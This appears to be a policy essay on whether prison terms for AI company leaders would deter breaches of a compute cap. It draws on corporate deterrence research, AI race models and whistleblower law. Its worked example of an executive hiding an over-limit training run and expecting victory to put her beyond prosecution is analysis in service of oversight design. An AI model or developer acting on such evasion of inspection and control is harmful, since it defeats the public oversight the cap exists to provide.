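Researchers also asked nursing home directors how severe a one-year jail sentence for the home's owner would be. Among the 64 directors who owned all or part of their home, the answers did not predict compliance with the quality-of-care rules. This is weak evidence against prison as a deterrent. No court had ever imprisoned anyone for breaking those rules, so a director could dread jail without expecting to go there. Many breaches may also have resulted from old buildings or poor organization, which fear cannot easily fix. A chief executive deciding whether to approve an AI training run has a much clearer choice.

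Makkai and Braithwaite's follow-up, *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), used data collected over time and partly confirmed that nursing home directors who thought detection was likely ran more compliant homes.

### Combining the studies

In a 2014 meta-analysis, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues found 265 eligible studies of legal efforts to prevent corporate crime. They could calculate average effects across studies for only 19 of 40 categories of intervention. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. The studies with the weakest methods tended to report the strongest effects, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from flaws in the research. There was too little data to calculate an average effect of new laws on individuals.

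A second analysis by many of the same researchers, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Neither new laws nor punishment alone had a significant effect. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Only combinations of several measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

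The 2014 analysis had instead found that inspections had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. A result that changes this much between two analyses by largely the same team is not very secure. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' findings as "Low". Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the review as diligent but noted that many of the studies had limits for this kind of analysis.

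On the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* rates legal deterrence as "Ineffective" for both individuals and companies, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The rating uses only results for companies, and for punishment it depends on just ten studies. Their average effect was not statistically significant, which could mean that punishment has no effect, or that it has a useful effect that the studies were too small or too varied to detect.

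These reviews suggest that a prison sentence written into an AI law would probably achieve little by itself. It would be more likely to work alongside regular inspections, clear guidance and smaller penalties for lesser breaches.

### What executives lose and what they think about

Executives who get caught can lose their jobs even if they avoid prison. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement cases over false financial reporting between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of them had been fired. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, including prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

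These personal consequences are severe, but the study doesn't show how many other executives they deterred, and it cannot show how many offenders were never caught. The 2,206 people amount to about 77 a year nationwide, and an executive who expects to avoid being caught has little reason to fear these consequences. In a survey of finance chiefs that Ilia Dichev and colleagues published in 2013, 60% said companies misreport because they expect nobody to notice.

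The figures may also be out of date. CPA Practice Advisor describes a later study by Rajgopal, Amiram and Huang of 237 cases from 2003 to 2015, when changes in enforcement priorities had eased the consequences of misreporting.

For his 2016 book *Why They Do It*, Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes spoke or corresponded with nearly fifty convicted executives, including Bernard Madoff and Enron's former finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Many had given little thought to the possible consequences. They had often acted on intuition, surrounded by colleagues who treated the conduct as normal, and the people they harmed had seemed remote.

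If executives don't think about prison, longer sentences will not deter them. But Soltes could only interview people whom the threat had failed to deter, and they may prefer to remember themselves as thoughtless rather than calculating. Even so, the interviews suggest printing the maximum sentence above the signature on a compute declaration, so that an executive would have to think about the consequences before the training run began.

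### Prison compared with corporate fines

A direct comparison would need similar companies facing similar fines, with managers at some of them also facing prison. Price-fixing comes closest, because many countries fine companies for it but relatively few regularly imprison managers.

Scott Hammond, who led criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said that investigators had found cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison. If so, the threat of prison deterred people whom large European fines had not. But this is a prosecutor's account of cases he chose to describe, and cartels have another reason to avoid the United States, where customers can sue for three times their losses.

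In 2007 Deloitte surveyed companies and competition lawyers for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. Both groups ranked criminal penalties as the most important deterrent to breaking competition law. The companies ranked fines fourth, behind disqualification of directors and bad publicity. The survey is some of the most direct support for threatening individuals, but it recorded opinions, mostly from people who had presumably never joined a cartel. The respondents were also rating an untested threat, because no British court had yet imprisoned anyone for the cartel offence.

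Large financial penalties can also deter executives. In 1981 Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak published a study of American bakeries that fixed the price of bread. Profit margins fell after the Justice Department brought cases, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the threat of large damages claims from customers, not to the criminal penalties, which were mild at the time. Research on other kinds of corporate crime offers some evidence that fines deter, but mainly in the short term and when they are very high. The 3% maximum in the EU's AI Act may be too low to fairly test whether fines work.

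Judge Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright argue for both criminal penalties for cartel participants and debarment for managers who negligently fail to stop cartels, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Corporate Wrongdoing and Deterrence*. They base their argument on incentives and do not measure how many cartels such penalties would prevent.

The personal certificates required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offer another partial test. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated accounting estimates less after the Act passed in 2002. But companies increasingly changed their operations to improve reported profits, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which is usually legal. Executives seem to have avoided the conduct most likely to get them into trouble while pursuing the same goal in another way. Under a compute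 cap, developers might likewise stop exceeding the limit and put more effort into algorithms that achieve more with the same computation.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their companies' recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices did not react when executives certified on time or when they missed the deadline. Investors apparently did not think they had learned anything new from the certifications, though the requirement may still have affected executives.

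None of these studies isolates the effect of prison from other factors. They make it plausible that prison deters some executives whom a corporate fine would not, particularly when the fine is small and someone else pays it, but they do not show how large the difference is.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The most serious obstacle to measuring deterrence is that undetected offences go unrecorded. Suppose developers break a compute cap 100 times a year and inspectors find 30% of the breaches. The government then introduces prison terms and hires more inspectors. Breaches fall to 60, but inspectors now find 60% of them. The official count rises from 30 to 36, so the law appears to have failed even though breaches have fallen by 40%.

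For burglary, researchers can compare police records with surveys that ask households whether they have been victims, but Simpson and colleagues note that no comparable survey exists for corporate crime. Even the records of detected cases are unreliable. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2011) used hand-collected information on 1,099 SEC cases to examine biases in four commonly used databases.

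Offending can also influence enforcement. Regulators tend to send inspectors where they expect problems, so strict enforcement and frequent offending may appear together even if enforcement deters violations.

Reforms also tend to arrive together. In 2004 Congress raised the maximum prison term for price-fixing from three years to ten. The same law raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and gave companies more reason to confess. If there were fewer cartels afterwards, any of the three changes could have been responsible. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors, and it followed the collapse of Enron, which frightened boards and investors regardless of what Congress did.

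A government that adopted a compute cap could avoid some of these problems by starting random inspections a year before it introduced prison terms. If inspectors checked 50 of 500 large runs and found five over the limit, they could estimate that there were about 50 breaches in all, including unreported ones. They could then see whether the rate changed when managers became liable to prison. This might work under a cap as low as MIRI's, which many organizations could afford to break. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOPs, only a few companies might be able to break it, and a fall from two breaches to one could easily be due to chance.

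## Whether prison deters people who think the future is at stake

Most of that research concerns people who broke rules for money or to keep their jobs. The head of an AI company might instead exceed a compute cap because she thinks the future of civilization depends on who builds the most powerful AI.

Suppose Grace runs a frontier developer and believes that winning the race will decide whether humanity flourishes. She also believes that if she holds back, a worse company or government will win instead. And she expects that if she wins, her AI will make her too powerful or too useful to prosecute. Ten years in prison might then seem minor to her compared with what is at stake. She would expect to go to prison only if she neither won nor caused the catastrophe that the cap exists to prevent, since after such a catastrophe there might be no courts left to try her.

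The threat of prison could even make the race more dangerous, because cautious rivals who feared it would drop out and leave the race to people like Grace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about precautions in general, warning that developers willing to abandon safety may win the race.

### How much of this AI leaders believe

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has publicly expressed something close to Grace's first two beliefs. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called powerful AI an inevitable rite of passage "which will test who we are as a species". Semafor summarized the essay as urging democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands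 of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has called its strategy a calculated bet that, since powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-minded companies should be among those in front.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also thinks it matters a great deal who controls the technology. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he warned that it could be "extremely dystopian" for one person or company to use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

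In these statements, neither man claims that winning would put him above the law or that he would break a cap to win. Altman lists one lab having too much power among the dangers to avoid. But a leader who expected to escape punishment would have little reason to announce it, so the public record is not enough to determine what either man expects or would do.

### What a ten-year sentence is worth

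A simple formula shows how Grace's beliefs weaken the threat:

Expected punishment = p(1 − s)Dd

Here p is the chance of conviction, s is the chance that success makes punishment impossible, D is the sentence in years, and d is a discount for delay. All the inputs are invented. Suppose p is 0.4, s is 0.25 and D is 10. Grace would go to prison four years after the breach, and each year of delay takes 10% off the weight she gives the sentence, so d is 0.9^4, or about 0.656. The expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.75 × 10 × 0.656, or about 2.0 years.

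She would weigh an expected two years in prison against what the breach might achieve. Suppose she would be willing to serve 40 years to guarantee that her company built the first powerful AI and built it safely. She would then accept an expected two years for any breach that raised the chance of that outcome by more than about 5 percentage points, since 5% of 40 is two. The last column of the table gives this break-even figure for each case.

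| Case | p | s | Sentence | Delay | Expected punishment | Gain that would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 years | 4 years | 2.0 years | 5 points |
| Doubled sentence | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20 years | 4 years | 3.9 years | 10 points |
| Early detection | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 years | 1 year | 7.7 years | 19 points |
| Grace almost sure that victory protects her | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 years | 4 years | 0.3 years | Less than 1 point |

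Doubling the sentence deters much less than detecting the breach early, and probably less than the table suggests, because longer sentences seem to bring diminishing returns. Most of the benefit of early detection comes from the higher chance of conviction, which multiplies the expected punishment by 2.25. The shorter delay multiplies it by 1.37, and the lower chance of escaping punishment by succeeding multiplies it by 1.27.

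The last row is the hardest for supporters of prison to answer. Grace's own estimate of the chance of escape is what matters, and a government cannot easily change it by passing a law.

Early detection also lets inspectors stop the run, a benefit the formula leaves out. If they have a 90% chance of stopping it before it produces anything useful, a breach that would have improved Grace's chances by 12 points improves them by only 1.2. Prison might not deter her, but if she cares only about winning, the smaller gain gives her less reason to break the rules. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar idea in its model, where developers who ignore safety may be found out. Nobody then adopts their product, so they lose the whole benefit of developing it.

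The 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles the doubled sentence in the table. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that violators could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. For someone like Grace, losing the model might be a worse threat than another ten years in prison. The same article says the bill would apply to certain company decision-makers who violate it recklessly, so prosecutors might not have to prove that she knew she was breaking the law.

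### When the rule binds her rivals too

Grace's second belief, that somebody worse will win if she holds back, depends on what her rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

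The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose capability varies between 0 and μ, there are n teams with enmity e, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. A small cut in safety, x, raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, but adds x/n to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The two effects balance when the safety level is μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams take full precautions.

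When two teams compete and μ and enmity are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, the chance is 80%. If there are only two teams and enmity drops to 0.5, with μ still at 1, both take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues do not model laws or punishments, though they suggest that teams might agree to leave this equilibrium. Extending their model shows why such an agreement would matter to Grace. Suppose that obeying the rule means taking full precautions, and that her only rival ignores the rule and keeps its safety level at 0.5. If Grace obeys, she has a 12.5% chance of building a safe AI first. If she matches her rival's safety level, she wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, so her chance is 25%, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than if she obeys.

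If the rival obeys, Grace has a 50% chance of building a safe AI first by obeying too. Her best way to cheat is to lower her safety level to about 0.82, which raises her chance of winning to 67% and her chance of winning safely to about 54.4%. She gains only 4.4 percentage points and creates a 12% risk of disaster where there was none.

By the earlier arithmetic, the 10-year sentence would be just enough to deter Grace if her rival obeyed. If her rival didn't, even 20 years would be too little, though early detection would still work. These margins are narrow and come from invented numbers, and a compute cap is only a rough equivalent of a safety level. But the example shows that a penalty only has to outweigh what one more breach would add to Grace's chances, not the whole future of civilization, and what the breach adds may be much less when her rivals are complying.

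The reply fails if Grace would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case, an enmity above 1, out of their model. The reply also fails if she does not believe her rivals are complying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

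Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows how capable both are. But the teams they describe have no agreement that needs verifying. Under a cap, inspectors could confirm that each developer's runs stayed below the limit without revealing what its models could do.

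An experiment offers some support for the idea that people respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

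These results pose problems for both sides of the argument. They suggest that binding rivals could reduce unsafe behaviour, but raising the chance of a penalty did not, even though it ought to work better than making the penalty harsher. The findings about rivals also came from unplanned exploratory analyses, and the players risked losing only a payoff in a game, which is a much smaller threat than prison.

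### What the calls to slow down reveal

If developers race mainly because they fear one another, their leaders should welcome a rule that binds everyone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The full text, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

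Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Of the 1,134 signatures on a copy of the list made that day, 267 were anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

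In September Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He later said that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, but stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from release (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A company that followed Musk's suggestion could still break a compute cap, because the cap applies to training.

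These statements fit the theory that competition drives the race, but competition may not be the only motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A rule that bound China would address only the first reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. A clear answer would reveal more about his motives than another general call for caution.

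Making such calls also requires little sacrifice. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Alberto chose to take Amodei's September essay at face value, but notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed it as marketing before Anthropic's planned share offering. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not delivered everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

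The leaders support binding rules, but not necessarily prison for breaking them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties that would be tied to a developer's worldwide annual revenue and would rise with repeated violations.

Governments may be harder to persuade than companies. President Trump rejected the calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Officials who thought like this would be unlikely to agree to a cap, and Grace would be right to doubt that a rival country would obey one.

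### People who break the law for a cause

Researchers have hardly studied executives who commit crimes out of conviction. The nearest evidence concerns political violence. In 2009 the criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte published a study of six British measures against violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks. Overall, they found more evidence that the measures provoked more violence than that they deterred it.

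An earlier study by Dugan, LaFree and Alex Piquero examined more than a thousand attempted aircraft hijackings. Metal detectors and checkpoint policing, which made hijackers more likely to get caught, seemed to discourage hijackings, but the effect was significant only for hijackings that were not terrorism. This weakens the reply that early detection would deter committed offenders. Detection can still prevent the offense itself, as when a metal detector keeps a gun off a plane or an inspector stops a training run.

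Research on "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for money, suggests another approach. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments with Israeli settlers and with Palestinians. Offering material benefits for giving up something sacred made committed participants angrier. They became less hostile to a deal when the other side also had to give up something it held sacred. The parallel with a cap is loose, but Grace might accept a limit more readily if she saw her rivals make a painful concession too.

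These findings apply only partly to AI executives. Members of an armed group may expect their community to honour them for going to prison, and they can work in small secret cells. Grace has investors, a public reputation and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. The backlash in Northern Ireland also followed measures such as imprisonment without trial, which angered whole communities. Prosecuting one executive for breaking a published limit would be much less likely to cause such anger. The studies are most relevant to the rare leader who would accept ruin for the cause, and they give little reason to think a longer sentence would stop her.

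The Chinese scientist He Jiankui is a closer comparison in some ways. In 2018 he announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, and he told a scientific conference that he was proud of it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. But China had no specific criminal offence of implanting edited embryos at the time, so his case does not show whether a clear threat of prison would have stopped him.

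### The people Grace would need

Grace cannot train a frontier model alone, and the engineers, managers and financiers she needs may hold weaker convictions. A bank that lends her money stands to earn only interest, so it has little reason to share her view of prison. If a breach needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 take part is about 8%.

Real people do not decide independently, and Grace could choose those most loyal to her. Some might be more committed than she is. But shared concern about the future can also make employees more cautious. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Such people might object strongly if it secretly broke a cap.

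The threat of prison did not prevent the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, but it helped prosecutors convict the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He said he wanted to earn money in order to do as much good as possible. His colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he would flip a coin if one outcome might destroy the world and the other made it more than twice as good. Bankman-Fried fought the charges, while Ellison and two other senior colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. But they had taken part in the fraud and turned against him only after the company failed.

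In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years, partly to keep him from doing further harm. Police who arrest Grace during a run can likewise keep her away from the chips without changing her mind about the future.

But an arrest might not keep Grace away from her company for long, because wealthy defendants often get bail. Bankman-Fried spent months at his parents' home before Kaplan jailed him for trying to influence witnesses. A court could forbid Grace to contact her company or use its systems, but unless it also stopped the training run, her deputy could finish training the model before her trial began.

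## What the threat does to reporting, cooperation and honesty inside a lab

Grace's secret training run would fail if one of her engineers told the authorities in time. Personal liability could raise or lower the chance of that. An engineer who has already helped with the run may confess in return for immunity, before a colleague does. But employees who fear prosecution may stop putting warnings in writing, or call a lawyer before they report an accident, so the company and its regulator would learn less about dangers.

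### Why an engineer might confess first

American antitrust law has the best-known system for rewarding confessions. Since 1994, people who fixed prices or rigged bids have been able to avoid criminal charges by reporting the offence. The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy For Individuals* applies to people who come forward on their own, not as part of their company's confession. They must report the offence before the Department's Antitrust Division hears about it from anyone else, tell the whole truth and keep cooperating. People who coerced others into taking part or were clearly the ringleader do not qualify.

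An applicant first asks for a "marker", which holds her place in the queue while she gathers evidence. She must give her name, because the Division seems to have stopped granting anonymous markers, according to JD Supra. Once she has supplied enough information, she receives a conditional leniency letter, and she must then show that she meets all the criteria (Department of Justice, 2022).

Only the first person or company to report a cartel qualifies for leniency, so the Division warns companies that their own employees may report first. If a company reports before any investigation has begun, the staff who confess with it also escape charges. An employee who waits for the company to report takes a risk, since it may decide not to apply, as *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* points out.

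Suppose Hannah and Ivan, two engineers, helped hide a run that broke a compute cap. If both stay silent, inspectors have a 30% chance of finding out, in which case each goes to prison for four years. If only one confesses, that person goes free and the other is certain to be convicted. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows Hannah's expected years in prison.

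| | Ivan stays silent | Ivan confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah stays silent | 1.2 | 4 |
| Hannah confesses | 0 | 2 |

Whatever Ivan does, Hannah does better by confessing, and the same is true for Ivan. But if both confess, each can expect two years, more than the 1.2 years they could expect if they trusted each other to keep quiet.

But confessing has other drawbacks. Suppose Hannah thinks a reputation as an informer would be as bad as 18 months in prison. She would then confess only if she thought there was more than a 37.5% chance that Ivan would confess. The authorities could therefore get a confession just by making each of them doubt the other.

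If the law punished only the company, every number in the table would be zero and immunity would be worth nothing to Hannah. This is one of the better arguments for personal liability, and it holds even if few people go to prison.

The evidence from cartels is encouraging but indirect. In a 2009 study of American cartel cases from 1985 to 2005, the economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries rose after the Justice Department expanded its leniency programme for companies in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. This is what one would expect if cartels first became easier to catch and then became rarer. Miller estimated that the detection rate rose by 62% and the rate at which cartels formed fell by 59%, but these figures depend on his statistical model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

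Miller's study also concerned leniency for companies. Relatively few individuals have applied for leniency on their own. Scott Hammond, the former antitrust enforcement chief, argued that the policy for individuals was valuable mainly because it frightened companies into applying before an employee did.

Immunity for the first person to report might work less well inside an AI developer than in a cartel. Cartel members work for rival firms and have good reason to distrust one another, while Hannah and Ivan may be friends who own shares in the same company. But a large run needs many more than two people, and any of them could report first. Denying immunity to ringleaders would also suit a compute cap, because the engineers could still get immunity but the executive who gave the order could not.

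### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Immunity does not help an employee who has done nothing wrong. She may need money to make up for a lost career, or at least a guarantee that her employer cannot punish her.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The government has recovered about $85 billion under the Act since Congress strengthened it in 1986, according to *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (Chuck Grassley's office, 2026).

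Awards for whistleblowers seem to bring cases to light. A 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often seek awards under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

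The EU's 3% limit would allow a fine on OpenAI of up to $1.5 billion, based on the later revenue figures. Under the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower would receive between $150 million and $450 million for a fine that size, which could be worth more than almost any engineer's shares. But the award would come out of the company's fine, so a law that replaced corporate fines with prison terms would raise no money to pay whistleblowers.

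Congress has so far considered protecting AI whistleblowers but not paying them awards. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would bar AI companies from retaliating against people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

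Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. But the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and on 1 December members were still pressing to add other provisions to the final text. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a new majority may take up whatever this Congress does not pass.

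The bill matters most for dangers that are not yet illegal, because it would protect someone who reported a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also limited its protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The infrastructure engineer who noticed that Frank's run had passed the cap would probably not qualify. But if the cap were law, California's general whistleblower statute should cover her, because it protects employees who report illegal conduct.

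A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers and require developers to report major incidents (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

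### Warnings that nobody writes down

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that some OpenAI employees warned that the company was not supervising its model tests closely enough, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If those executives had faced prison for ignoring such warnings, they might have listened, but they might also have told their staff to raise concerns only in person, or only with a lawyer present.

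The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where two recent cases put security chiefs at personal risk. In November 2016 hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen data, which covered some 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and did not tell the FTC about the new breach for a year.

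A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Sullivan was convicted for covering up a data breach rather than for the breach itself, so the sensible lesson for other security chiefs is to report breaches quickly.

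The case against Timothy Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, set a less helpful example. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates and used it to enter US government networks. In October 2023 the SEC sued Brown and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security. The case was civil, so Brown did not face prison. The SEC relied heavily on internal presentations and messages in which he and his colleagues had frankly discussed the weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

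A security chief reading the complaint could easily conclude that Brown would have been safer if his team had written less, even though it is reasonable to use a private admission to show that a public statement was false.

In a 2024 survey of 1,600 security chiefs by the security company Proofpoint, 66% said they were concerned about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join a company that did not insure them against it. In a survey by Splunk, another security company, 21% said they had been pressured not to report a compliance problem, but 59% said they would blow the whistle if their employer ignored the rules. Both surveys gathered opinions for companies that sell security products, and neither shows that anyone now writes fewer warnings.

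A study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods provides better evidence, drawn from more than sixty interviews with people who deal with data breaches. They found that companies often have lawyers direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential. The lawyers may tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a report at all. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

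However, the lawyers in that study were mainly worried about lawsuits against the company. The threat of fines and damages can therefore suppress evidence too, so a government that punished only companies would still face the problem. Personal liability probably makes it worse, because employees who might have disagreed with the company's lawyers would have their own reasons to keep quiet.

### How aviation treats mistakes

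Airlines depend on pilots and controllers to report errors that nobody else noticed. In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. NASA removes the names from the reports and looks for patterns.

If a pilot reports a mistake within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it normally will not fine her or suspend her licence. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and she must not have had another violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

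In 2001, Denmark began letting air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, almost certainly because controllers had become more willing to report them. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in which nobody was hurt, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes that controllers' incident reports then fell by half. Each case is a single before-and-after comparison, but both suggest that controllers report less when they can be punished.

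In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and other aviation bodies urged governments not to prosecute people over accidents except for sabotage and wilful or especially reckless conduct. Supporters of prosecution reply that ordinary carelessness can kill hundreds of people and that bereaved families deserve a public trial. The disagreement is mostly about negligence. A compute offence that required knowledge would fit the aviation bodies' exception, but one that required only negligence, and could convict Frank for failing to add up three figures, probably would not.

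Several American bills would create incident reporting for AI. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would make reporting voluntary (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act in the House would require developers to report safety incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and one of its authors is reworking it to expand that duty (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Reporting under both bills would depend on what engineers tell their employers. If Congress also threatened those engineers with prison, it would have to decide whether prosecutors could use the reports against them.

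### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors need evidence of what a particular person knew, and junior staff tend to leave more of it because they write the code and the messages, while senior executives set deadlines in meetings. Prosecutors can therefore blame someone who had little control over the decision.

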